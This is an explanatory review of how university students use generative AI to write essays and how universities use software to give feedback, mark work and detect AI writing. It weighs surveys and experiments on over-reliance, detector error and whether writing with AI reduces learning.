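# Over-reliance on AI-generated text and algorithmic bias in the assessment of student writing

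## How is AI used to write and judge student work?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other material on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, university students have used generative AI to plan, draft and revise work that counts towards their degrees. Universities use software to comment on that work, mark it and estimate whether a machine wrote it.

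These practices raise two concerns. The first is over-reliance, as students may use AI in place of thinking they need to practise, or accept its output without checking it. The second is algorithmic bias, which is systematic error by software that affects one group of people more than another. For example, a marking program would be biased if it gave lower marks to equally good essays by writers who learned English as a second language.

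Students and universities can use AI at several stages of an essay. The student may draft or revise it with a chatbot, a program may comment on the draft, a detector may check the finished text for signs of AI writing, and a person or a program then marks it.

### Writing the essay

The main AI tool students use is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Developers build an LLM by training a program to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large amount of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct continuations slightly more probable. Further training, much of it on examples and ratings of good answers, makes the model follow instructions. When a student types a request, the model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text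 is, picks one, adds it to the text so far and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The generated text is mostly new, so it usually has no original document behind it. It is fluent whether or not it is true, because the model favours plausible continuations, which can be false. The same model that writes essays will also comment on or mark a draft if the student pastes one in and asks.

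Nearly all British undergraduates now use AI. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) presents a poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates that the research firm Savanta ran in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a UK think tank. The answers were weighted to match the wider student population, with a reported margin of error of about 3%. Some 95% of the students had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 66% in the 2024 survey, and 94% had used it for assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier.

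The 94% counts every student who ticked at least one item on a list of uses, and the most common uses don't involve submitting AI-written text. In the poll, 61% had asked AI to explain a concept, 49% to summarise an article, 40% to suggest ideas for research and 39% to structure their thoughts. A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into assessed work. Only 12% had put AI text directly into an assignment, but that share has risen from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

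Other polls find more students who don't use AI. FE News' *UK Student AI Use Hits 71% as 75% Face ‘AI Detector Anxiety’* (2026) reports that 71% of UK students use AI for their studies. Researchers who polled students at seven UK universities classed 32% as "conscientious objectors", according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*. In the United States, Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) reports that 57% of students used AI for coursework at least weekly and about one in five used it daily, based on an October 2025 survey of about 3,800 students from an opt-in online panel. Price's *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (2026) reports that 13% of students in the same study never used it for schoolwork.

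Some of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions. A checklist that includes searching the internet with AI will count students who would answer "no" if simply asked whether they use AI for their studies. It is therefore fair to say that nearly all British undergraduates use AI only on the broadest definition of use.

Use also varies between groups of students. In Gallup's sample, 27% of men and 17% of women used AI daily. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 59% of students had used text generators if their household's main earner had a managerial or professional job, compared with 51% if the main earner did manual work or had no job. St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) found that 28% of students at that US college had not used generative AI during the school year. International students and those who were the first in their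 family to attend college were among the more frequent users.

All these figures depend on what students choose to admit. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, partly tested this by asking 1,003 US students about their peers as well as themselves. Whitford (2026) reports in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* that 23% said they draft essays with AI, while 54% said their peers do. For pasting in AI text with little editing, the figures were 8% and 50%. The two economists think that some students are hiding their own cheating and that students may overestimate how much others cheat. A student might also answer "yes" about peers because of one bad case. The figures were much closer for asking AI to explain a difficult concept, a harmless use (61% for oneself, 58% for peers), which suggests that students mainly misreport or misjudge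 the embarrassing uses. The true rate of pasting is probably above 8%, but this kind of survey can't establish how far above.

Turnitin, which sells text-checking software to universities, estimates AI use with a detector, so its figures don't depend on students being honest about it. *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that the detector gave 19.4% of student submissions in US higher education an AI-writing score above 80%, roughly double the rate in the UK and Australia. Nobody confirmed that these students had used AI, so the reliability of the figures depends on the detector's accuracy.

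What students type into the chatbot is harder to discover, and for that the best evidence here is small. Madsen Hardy, Fassihi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use in College Writing Classes*, studied six first- and second-year writing classes at Boston University. The instructors gave students paid ChatGPT accounts, taught them various ways to use the tool and allowed them to submit work of which up to half was AI text. Of the 89 students enrolled, 50 let the researchers read their papers and 34 also handed over chat logs. The researchers sorted 290 requests by purpose:

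| What the student asked for | Share of requests |
| --- | --- |
| Revision of existing text | 24.5% |
| Explanation of a text or idea | 23.8% |
| New text | 18.6% |
| Planning and ideas | 13.1% |
| Help with finding sources | 10.7% |
| Comments on a draft | 10.0% |

Students were allowed to have AI write half of their papers, but most used it less than that. By their own labelling, about half included no AI text, and AI supplied 8.2% of the words across all 50 papers. These students were volunteers in classes that discussed AI openly, so others may well behave differently.

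Thirteen of the 50 had learned English as a foreign language, and their use of AI surprised the researchers. Only 4.8% of their requests asked for an explanation, against 34.1% among native speakers. AI text made up 5.2% of the words in their papers, against 9.8% for native speakers, but this comparison is fragile because only four of the thirteen used any AI text. Madsen Hardy and colleagues also report that non-native speakers asked for revision about twice as often, but the percentages for the two groups are inconsistent with the overall total. The sevenfold gap in requests for explanation is the firmer result. None of these findings supports the common assumption that non-native speakers rely on AI more than their classmates do.

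### Comments on the draft

AI feedback means machine-written comments on a student's draft. Students often get it on their own by pasting the draft into a chatbot and asking what is wrong with it. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a Cambridge-led research group, notes that many students report doing this, even for high-stakes essays.

Universities are also trying out tools of their own. Jisc, a non-profit body that supports the digital infrastructure of British colleges and universities, has run year-long pilots of AI marking and feedback with staff and students from 38 institutions. Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI* reports that the most effective and least risky use was in formative assessment, which is work that students do for practice and comments. A poor comment on a practice essay wastes some of the student's time but can be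 ignored, whereas a wrong mark on a final essay can change a degree result.

### Checking who wrote it

When the student uploads the finished essay, two quite different checks may run on it, often from the same company.

Plagiarism checking, the older method, compares an essay's wording with a large store of existing texts and highlights the passages that match, with a link to each source. Turnitin's *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range* reports that 6.16% of submissions to the company since April 2023 have overlapped with existing texts by more than 80%. Of those, 91% mainly matched other student papers, 7.8% internet sources and about 1% publications. A lecturer can compare the source with the essay and decide whether the student copied, quoted properly or merely used a stock phrase.

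An AI detector uses statistical features of a student's writing to estimate whether a machine produced it, and gives the lecturer a score. A language model composes new text, so there is normally no source to match the writing against. If the student denies using AI, the lecturer and student have no second document to consult.

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector labels as AI-written, and a false negative is an AI-written text that it labels as human-written.

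A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels as AI-written. If 1,000 students write their own essays and the detector flags 20 of them, the rate is 2%. People often confuse this with the share of flagged essays that are human-written, which can be far higher. Suppose another 100 students hand in AI-written essays and the detector flags 80 of those. Of the 100 essays it has now flagged, 20% are human-written, although the false positive rate is still 2%.

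### Marking it

Human examiners still mark most university essays. Automated scoring, in which software assigns the mark, is older than chatbots. Earlier programs, common in large standardised tests, measured features such as length and vocabulary and weighted them based on essays that humans had already marked. A language model can instead take the marking criteria and the essay as input and produce a mark with reasons.

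Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026) reports that ten universities in the Jisc pilots have been testing Graide, a platform that drafts marks and comments from a rubric (a written list of criteria) and a set of example essays. An academic confirms the result before it goes to the student. This check provides less protection if the academic only approves the software's suggestion without judging the essay. Jisc concedes that the check can be hard to maintain, and recommends methods such as parallel marking, in which a person marks the same work alongside the software. Participants found that the tools gave more accurate and consistent results when staff had set clear criteria from the start.

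A machine has to meet a higher standard to score student writing than to give feedback on it. A comment can help even if another reader would have made a different one, but a mark ranks students against each other, so it has to mean the same thing for each of them.

### What a good essay proves

A mark from a person or an AI system is useful only if the assessment has validity, the degree to which it measures the knowledge or skill it is meant to measure. An essay meant to test historical argument has low validity if a student who cannot make one can still get a top mark.

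*Making AI work for students* (2026), by England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, with the sector body Advance HE, draws on conversations with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. It concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without demonstrating the knowledge and skills being assessed, and that detectors do not reliably identify when they have done so.

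Before chatbots, a good take-home essay was reasonable evidence that a student could write well, although some students plagiarised or had help from relatives or paid ghostwriters. Now, ordinary use of AI can make a student's essay better than anything the student could write alone. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Fan and colleagues in which students who wrote with AI improved their essays more than the comparison groups did, but showed no advantage in what they knew afterwards or could apply to a new task.

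Hossain and Nawmi distinguish four ways of relying on AI in writing. Strategic users decide in advance what they want from the tool and check its output. Instrumental users hand over surface tasks, such as grammar, and make the argument themselves. Dialogic users treat the chatbot as a discussion partner and write up their own conclusions. Dependent users hand over the ideas and the argument too. All four are forms of cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid, but only dependent users offload the thinking that an essay is usually meant to exercise.

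A course may have good reason to assess what students can do with AI, particularly if their future jobs will involve it, and the Office for Students accepts that such assessments can be worthwhile when staff design them with care. But a dependent user and a strategic user can submit polished essays that look the same. To tell them apart, a university has to set a test or essay that students do without AI, and it needs secure assessment, such as a supervised exam, to be sure that they don't use it.

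## How could relying on AI weaken a student's own reasoning?

The concern about over-reliance assumes that writing an essay makes a student think in ways that reading a finished essay doesn't, since otherwise a student would lose little by leaving the writing to a chatbot. If the assumption is right, AI could take away practice that students need and make them worse at noticing what they don't understand. These are hypotheses, and some have much better support than others.

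### Writing as a way of thinking

*Cognitive Operations in Constructing Main Points in Written Composition* (Bereiter, Burtis and Scardamalia, 1988) describes two ways of producing an essay. In knowledge telling, the writer recalls something relevant to the essay question, writes it down and uses that as the cue for the next sentence. This can produce a sensible essay because the writer's memory already has some order and the type of essay supplies a layout, such as a position followed by reasons. But the main point is one the writer already had in mind.

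In knowledge transforming, the writer moves between problems of content (what is true, and whether the writer's beliefs fit together) and problems of rhetoric (what the essay needs to persuade), and work on one creates work on the other. A writer looking for an example to strengthen an argument might find that the best one only partly supports the claim, change the claim, and then have to reorganise the essay around it. On this account, selecting evidence, ordering claims and noticing gaps produce understanding because they can force writers to change their minds.

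The researchers asked 36 schoolchildren and six adults to think aloud while planning an essay on whether children should choose their own school subjects. They checked each plan for six moves: searching for a main point, narrowing the topic, fitting an idea to the main point, checking that all the ideas hold together, choosing a structure and reviewing the whole plan. People whose main point was little more than a yes or no made almost none of these moves. They typically reached their point in about 15 seconds, while those with more developed points took over six minutes. Only four people reached the highest level, with a distinct idea such as letting choice increase with age, and they averaged 4.75 of the six moves.

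All four were adults, so the result partly reflects age and education. Within each age group, people who made more moves still tended to plan better main points (a correlation of 0.49), but the study can't show that they learned anything lasting from the moves.

Classroom studies provide better evidence that students learn by writing. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay's *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (2020) pooled studies in which school pupils wrote about what they were learning, and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations. That would put the average pupil who wrote ahead of about 62% of pupils who didn't. A summary of the same analysis, Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), reports a gain of 0.42 for argumentative writing, but this figure comes from only seven studies and has a wide confidence interval (0.17 to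 0.67). The pupils were in grades 1 to 12, so the benefit for university students could be larger or smaller.

### Losing the practice

Cognitive offloading is much older than AI. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives everyday examples such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. Most offloading is harmless. The risk arises when a tool removes the effort through which a person would have learned.

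Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured this trade-off in three experiments with 172 people each. Participants copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorise several pictures at each look, or offload by looking back repeatedly. In the first experiment, half the participants had to wait two seconds before each look. They looked back less and did worse at the copying, but remembered the arrangements better in a later surprise test.

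Psychologists call an obstacle that helps learning a "desirable difficulty". By analogy, struggling to find an argument may be what teaches a student to argue, even if it is slow and unpleasant.

The later experiments complicate the analogy. When people knew about the memory test but chose how much to offload, offloading was still associated with worse memory. But people almost completely made up for the loss when the researchers told them about the test and forced them to offload as much as possible. People who intend to learn can apparently use the saved effort to do so, at least when they only have to remember where some pictures go.

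*A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) compares AI with two earlier aids. A calculator takes over a routine part of a larger problem, and students have usually learned arithmetic before they get one. Reasoning takes far longer to learn. Satellite navigation takes over nearly the whole task of finding the way. People who use it more tend to know their surroundings less well, though this is partly because people who are bad at navigating use it more.

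A chatbot can correct the spelling in an essay, or it can produce the analysis the student was meant to practise. Kelly and Burkell argue that critical thinking comes only with practice, so a student who repeatedly leaves the analysis to AI may never learn to do it. This is plausible, but *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) describes concerns about long-term harm from offloading mental work in general as still mainly speculative.

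### Checking less and feeling surer

Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning how to tackle a task or noticing that an explanation doesn't make sense. Students who write alone have to do some of this, because a weak paragraph stays weak until they see what is wrong with it. A chatbot's text looks finished straight away, so students have less to prompt them to check it.

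Hossain and Nawmi report that in an experiment by Fan and colleagues, students who wrote with AI put less effort into working out what the task required and evaluating their work. Fan and colleagues called this pattern "metacognitive laziness". The name suggests a lasting habit, which a single writing task can't reveal. Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, argues that claims about laziness or lost skills need studies that follow students over time.

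Questionnaires often can't show whether relying on AI causes students to disengage or the reverse. AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a six-item scale, with items such as whether students use AI for assignments to avoid thinking too hard. Among 144 health and social-care students in Hong Kong, those with higher scores were more disaffected with their learning. AI may have led them to put in less effort, or students who already avoided effort may have found AI a convenient way to do so.

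Fluent text could make the problem worse, because readers may mistake the ease of following an explanation for understanding it, and a chatbot's prose is usually easy to follow. There is little direct evidence for this. Some experiments found that people overrated their own knowledge after using search engines, but Florean and colleagues note that other researchers haven't always been able to replicate the reported side effects of offloading.

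An older result suggests which students might be most at risk. In a second experiment by Bereiter and colleagues, pupils wrote an essay and later read someone else's statement of its main point. Some of these statements were deliberately wrong, giving a minor point as the main one. Seven of the eight fifth-graders who received such a statement thought it expressed their point more clearly than their own essay did, compared with one of eight pupils in grade 11. The researchers' explanation is that the younger pupils had never set out to make a main point, so they had nothing to compare the statement with. The groups were tiny, but a student who asks a chatbot for an essay before forming a view is in a similar position to those younger pupils.

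Students might also spend less time revising a text when they think AI wrote it, though this may not make them miss more problems. In *Generative AI in academic writing* (Radtke and Rummel, 2025), 303 learners revised two texts, one labelled as a peer's work and the other as AI-generated. They spent less time on the text with the AI label, especially if they trusted AI or tended to let it do the work, but the label had no effect on how many problems they found or how many changes they made. A follow-up, *How Learners Detect Revision Occasions in Texts Labeled as Peer-Written or AI-Generated* (Radtke, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), gave 152 learners the same text under one label or the other and again found no significant difference in the problems they detected.

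A study of 303 learners compared how they revised text labelled as written by AI or by a peer, and the number of revisions didn't differ. *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook* (Rummel, Nachtigall and Panadero, 2026) overstates this study when it cites it as evidence that novices often revise AI text superficially, with less effort than they give their own drafts. More usefully, the study found that learners who had done more academic writing noticed more problems and revised more under either label, so students may need to learn to write before they can fix a chatbot's text.

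### One essay, two requests

Suppose a student has to argue for or against charging drivers to enter a city centre at busy times. The student asks a chatbot to explain "externality", a term from the reading list, and learns that it means a cost or benefit that falls on other people, such as the delay each extra car causes to the traffic behind it. The student still has to work out an argument. Later, short of time, the student asks the chatbot to write the case for the charge.

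The six moves from the planning experiment show how much thinking is left after each request:

| Mental step | After asking for an explanation | After asking for the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for a main point | Decide whether the delay that drivers cause justifies a charge | Accept or reject the reasons in the text |
| Narrow the topic | Decide whether to discuss air pollution | Nothing, unless the student wants a different focus |
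| Fit evidence to the point | Find that some low-paid workers have no bus to take, and answer this or qualify the claim | Question the evidence in individual paragraphs |
| Check that the ideas hold together | Notice that a charge low enough to be fair may be too low to reduce traffic | Look for contradictions in prose that reads smoothly |
| Choose a structure | Decide where to deal with objections | Nothing, unless the student reorganises the text |
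| Review the whole | Reread the plan and look for gaps | Reread the finished essay and look for gaps |

A student who asks AI for a whole argument can hand in the essay without thinking any further, though they can still choose to think a good deal about it. If the student asks only for an explanation, they still have to come up with an argument. They might do this by knowledge telling, writing down the first three reasons that come to mind, so avoiding AI doesn't guarantee much thought.

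Asking AI to explain a concept isn't always harmless either. Kelly and Burkell point out that many universities treat this as a responsible use of AI, although working out a hard concept alone may be what a course is trying to teach. A student in an economics course perhaps ought to struggle with "externality" for a while, whereas a student in a writing course probably loses nothing important by looking it up.

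### Measuring kinds of reliance

Hossain and Nawmi built the Generative AI Reliance Types Scale to measure the strategic, instrumental, dialogic and dependent use described earlier. Students rate 20 statements about their writing from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Answers from 382 undergraduates at a US university showed that strategic use has two parts, planning how to use AI and checking what it produces, and that many students do more of one than the other.

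| Kind of reliance | Example from the scale | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic (checking) | Verifying AI's facts against authoritative sources | 5.11 |
| Dialogic | Brainstorming with AI to explore new ideas | 4.29 |
| Instrumental | Having AI rephrase complex sentences | 3.92 |
| Strategic (planning) | Setting clear objectives before using AI | 3.54 |
| Dependent | Accepting AI's text by default, even when able to write it | 2.64 |

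Only 17 of the 382 students scored highest on dependent use. That is reassuring if they answered candidly, but students may not like to admit accepting AI-generated text unchecked. The scale also doesn't measure what they learned.

Students who brainstormed more with AI tended to score higher on dependence (a correlation of 0.55), while checking AI's output had almost no relation to dependence (−0.09). A student can therefore check every fact in an essay and still have relied on the chatbot for its argument.

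### The case for handing work over

Rummel and colleagues compare generative AI with the Thermomix, a kitchen machine that can lead a novice through a recipe or help an experienced cook attempt harder dishes. They argue that students who leave grammar and sentence-building to AI gain time to find sources, read them, combine them and revise more carefully. AI might also let students complete work that they otherwise couldn't because of a language barrier or special needs. They accept that students may not learn to write correct sentences themselves and need some prior knowledge to judge what AI gives them.

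AI could also give students more reasoning to do by acting as a tutor. Kelly and Burkell want students to wait until the later stages of schooling to use AI for complex tasks, but they see promise in a chatbot that asks questions and challenges assumptions. For the essay on road charges, it might ask who would pay the most and leave the student to work out an answer.

Better marks for essays written with AI don't show which of the two accounts is right, because both are consistent with AI improving the essay. The accounts differ on what students can do without AI afterwards. The route-planning experiments by Florean and colleagues offer a model for testing this. Some people practised with a pen for marking the map and then planned without it, while others practised without the pen and then received it. The pen can change how people plan as well as how difficult planning is. People can see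 a good route when the places are marked, but without marks they have to remember the places and plan a piece at a time. Practice with an aid may therefore teach a method that doesn't work without it.

Researchers could randomly assign students to write essays with or without AI for a term, record how they spend their time, and then have everyone write an argument about an unfamiliar policy without AI. If AI weakens reasoning, the students who had used it should be worse at choosing evidence and spotting gaps in the argument, even if their coursework was better. If AI instead frees effort for reasoning, they should have spent more time reading and revising during the term, and should do at least as well as the others on the test.

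AI's effect on a student's reasoning may well depend on what the student asks it to do. To test this, researchers would have to assign some students to ask only for explanations and others to ask for whole arguments. If students chose for themselves, those who asked for whole arguments might have been weaker or less interested from the start.

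## Do students who write with AI learn less?

Experiments that measure AI's effect on learning through a test or essay done without AI have produced conflicting results. In the best experiment on university essays, students with access to AI learned slightly more than those without it. In a Brazilian trial, students with access to AI remembered less six weeks after studying. Much of the difference probably comes from how long the students worked and what they asked the AI to do.

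### Thirty-five minutes to learn and write

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective US liberal arts college, in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They knew little about these topics beforehand, and got only 30% of the questions right on a first test. For one of the essays, students had to analyse the technical, economic and political barriers to carbon capture, decide which mattered most and support their choice with examples.

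The researchers ran two computer rooms at a time and randomly chose which one could use AI. Students in that room had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open and could use it however they liked or not at all. Students in the other room had Google, Wikipedia and the library website. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, 205 of them came back, not knowing they would be tested again. They answered ten more questions and wrote a 20-minute essay on a new question about the same topic, again without AI.

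On the immediate test, students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. The gains look smaller when counted in questions, since 7.2 points on a five-question test is about a third of a question per student.

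The immediate gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The gain after a week is less certain, because a gap that large would occur about 7% of the time even if AI access made no difference. The true effect after a week could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 8 points.

The essay scores suggest the same. Graders with postgraduate degrees marked the essays out of 10 without knowing which students had used AI, and the researchers averaged these marks with a language model's. Students who had access to AI scored 0.45 points higher than the others, who averaged 5.50. Some of that gain came from text the AI wrote, as an AI detector labelled 22 percentage points more of their text as AI-written than of the other students' text. But when they wrote without AI a week later, they still scored 0.33 points higher than the others, who averaged 4.47 (p = 0.083).

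When students had AI, the largest improvement was in organisation, but in the essays they later wrote without it, the clearest improvement was in the use of evidence and examples. ChatGPT may have supplied some of the structure in the first essay, while the students learned facts they could use on their own. The estimates for the separate qualities are too imprecise to confirm this.

About a third of the students with AI access never used the ChatGPT account, so these averages understate the effect of using it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that effect at 10.4 points on the immediate test, assuming that permission to use AI had no effect by itself.

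Cheating explains part of the immediate gain. During the first test, 1% of the students without AI access admitted using forbidden help, and the share was about 10 percentage points higher among those with access. The researchers estimate that rule-breaking accounts for around a fifth of the gain, but when they drop the students who admitted it, the gain falls by nearly half, to 0.15 standard deviations. Supervisors saw no cheating in the second session a week later and no student reported any, so cheating doesn't explain the gain measured then.

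AI may have helped because it changed how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but students with AI access spent about five percentage points less of that time on writing and four points more on reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task more, rating it 5.8 out of 10, compared with 5.2 in the group without AI.

Students with access to AI didn't think they had learned more than those without it, which is some evidence against the worry that fluent AI text makes students overconfident. They guessed that AI had raised their scores on the later test by 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Students without access overestimated the effect, guessing that AI would have raised their scores by 25.5 points.

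The time limit is important for interpreting these results. Students were in a supervised room with little else to do, so they had no reason to finish early, and AI couldn't save them time as it can at home. Contractor and Reyes say their findings don't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

### Tutoring and delegation

A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the students by what they had asked for. Some used ChatGPT as a tutor, asking it, for example, to explain a concept or comment on their own writing. Others delegated the work to it. Of those who used AI, 61% only sought tutoring, 27% did both and 9% only delegated. The remaining few went off topic.

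This table compares each group with all the students who had no AI access. The differences are in standard deviations.

| Use of AI | Students | Essay with AI available | Unaided essay a week later | Immediate test | Test a week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tutoring only | 46 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| Delegation only | 7 | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

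The seven students who only delegated to AI handed in by far the best essays and had lost the whole advantage a week later. The fall in their essay marks is statistically significant despite the small group, but their lower score on the later test could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54).

Some students asked AI both to write text and to explain things. A detector labelled more than half of their first essays as AI-written, yet they did about as well on the unaided work as students who only sought tutoring. Having AI write some of the text didn't obviously stop them learning, at least when they also asked it for explanations.

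The students chose how to use AI, so delegation may not have caused the difference. But because so few students only delegated, the average gain in this experiment mainly reflects tutoring. A class in which half the students delegated might well show a loss.

Contractor and Reyes use an economic model to explain why delegation would harm learning. In the model, a student divides effort between research and writing, and both produce knowledge. Both normally improve the essay too, since a student who understands carbon capture can write a better essay about it. An AI tutor makes each minute of reading more productive. With an AI ghostwriter, the quality of the essay no longer depends on the student's effort, so the student has less reason to read as well as to write.

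The logs fit this account. Students who only delegated spent about 32% less time on research than those who only sought tutoring. The model also implies that students who care only about the mark have the most reason to delegate. Before chatbots, they still had to learn something to get a good mark.

Experiments in which researchers influence how people use AI provide stronger evidence on this point, because learners don't choose their own groups. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI as a tutor, for example with a chatbot that withheld answers, a set sequence of prompts or a requirement to take notes. In four, steering raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't improve their exam results. In the sixth, students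 learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ChatGPT.

### Six weeks later

AI may lead students to study less when they can stop whenever they like. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk, rather than an essay, on a topic in artificial intelligence. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT, and the rest were told to use only books, articles, course notes and ordinary web searches. Forty-five days later, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions.

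The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group got 68.5%, so the ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower, or 16% lower in relative terms.

The ChatGPT group also studied for less time, an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank to 6.5 points but remained statistically significant. Barcaui concludes that shorter study time explains only part of the harm AI did. That may be right, but the adjusted comparison is weaker evidence than the original one because students reported their own hours. They also chose how long to work, so after the adjustment, hard-working and less committed students no longer balance out between the groups.

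The trial has other weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the final test, although about equal numbers dropped out of each group. Nobody checked whether the group without ChatGPT avoided AI, and any use of it in that group could have hidden part of a true difference. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics equally, so it is a rather indirect measure of what students remembered from their own preparation.

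Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the study had no test straight after the talks, and its published forgetting curves start both groups at 100%. The ChatGPT users may have forgotten more, or they may have learned less in the first place.

An experiment at Cairo University came closer to testing pure delegation. Nearly 100 final-year students submitted three graded essays over a month, and one group used ChatGPT to write them. The researchers then looked at the students' innovation, effort and attitudes to risk, partly with a computer game in which players tried to increase a street vendor's lemonade sales by changing the drink's colour, the amount of sugar and the position of the stand.

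According to the news outlet EnterpriseAM, the ChatGPT users became more willing to take risks. Mazen Hassan, the political scientist who led the work, thinks chatbots encourage people to try one answer after another because each attempt takes almost no effort. The article gives no effect sizes, and it's not clear that taking more risks is a loss, since a player has to experiment to find a better recipe. Hassan believes that AI is weakening students' critical thinking, but the evidence quoted for this, that students' English has suddenly improved and that almost none of them say they do the reading, comes from a teacher's observations and not from the experiment.

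### Brain activity and forgotten sentences

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a much-debated study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured people's brain activity as they wrote. The 54 participants, aged 18 to 39 and recruited from universities in the Boston area, wrote 20-minute essays in three sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used no tools.

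The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp. They measured connectivity, the degree to which signals at different electrodes are statistically related. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in the search-engine group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting a sentence from what they had just written.

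In a fourth session, 18 of the participants swapped conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and showed reduced brain connectivity in two of the frequency bands the researchers examined. Those who had been writing without AI used ChatGPT and remembered more. Kosmyna and colleagues argue that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt", a mental disadvantage that remains after people stop using the tool.

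Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, think the data support much less than this. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without explaining how they chose them or clearly showing how they allowed for the false positives that so many tests produce. A connection counted as significant only if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of significant connections doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was overall. Lower connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy, a shift of attention or lower motivation, so it doesn't necessarily mean less thinking.

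The fourth session bears most directly on lasting harm, but it is also the weakest part of the study. It reused earlier essay topics, so familiarity could have affected the results. No group kept the same tool for all four sessions. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, and there was no comparison group in the same position. Stanković and colleagues also found that two passages in the paper report opposite results for quoting in this session.

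The Decoder's *MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT* lists further limits that the researchers acknowledge. They tested only one chatbot, and they didn't separate brainstorming from drafting and revision, so the EEG results can't show which part of the thinking changed.

The difficulty with quoting in the earlier sessions is believable, since people are likely to remember less of the wording of a text they didn't write. But it isn't very informative, because someone could forget every sentence and still understand the argument, and the study doesn't report whether participants could explain theirs. The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group that used no tools, so outside help in general doesn't seem to be the problem.

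### Learning from a good example

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coach not crutch* that the Boston study did not directly test whether using ChatGPT made people worse writers. They ran three large experiments on that question and found that practising with AI improved people's writing. The participants were adults from a paid research website, mostly graduates, with an average age of about 40.

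In one experiment, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to read. They then either practised rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, practised alone or didn't practise. Finally, they all rewrote a different letter without AI.

Participants who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. A day later the gap was 0.41. The AI group had made about a quarter as many keystrokes during practice and said they had put in less effort. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI.

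However, practising alone was a weak alternative, since people who did it wrote no better a day later than people who hadn't practised at all. Rewriting a letter for a few minutes, with little to compare it against, apparently teaches almost nothing.

Another experiment, with 2,997 participants, compared practising with AI to getting help from professional editors. The editors had an average of 25 years' experience and gave participants comments and a rewritten letter. On the unaided test, people who had practised with AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than those helped by editors, and 0.46 higher than those who had searched Google for tips and examples. But when independent readers judged which applicants they would interview, the AI and editor groups did equally well.

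In the remaining experiment, with 2,003 people, participants who only looked at a letter that AI had rewritten, and couldn't edit it, improved as much as those who had practised with the tool. The gains seem to have come from seeing a good example, so the effort that AI saved in these experiments contributed little to learning.

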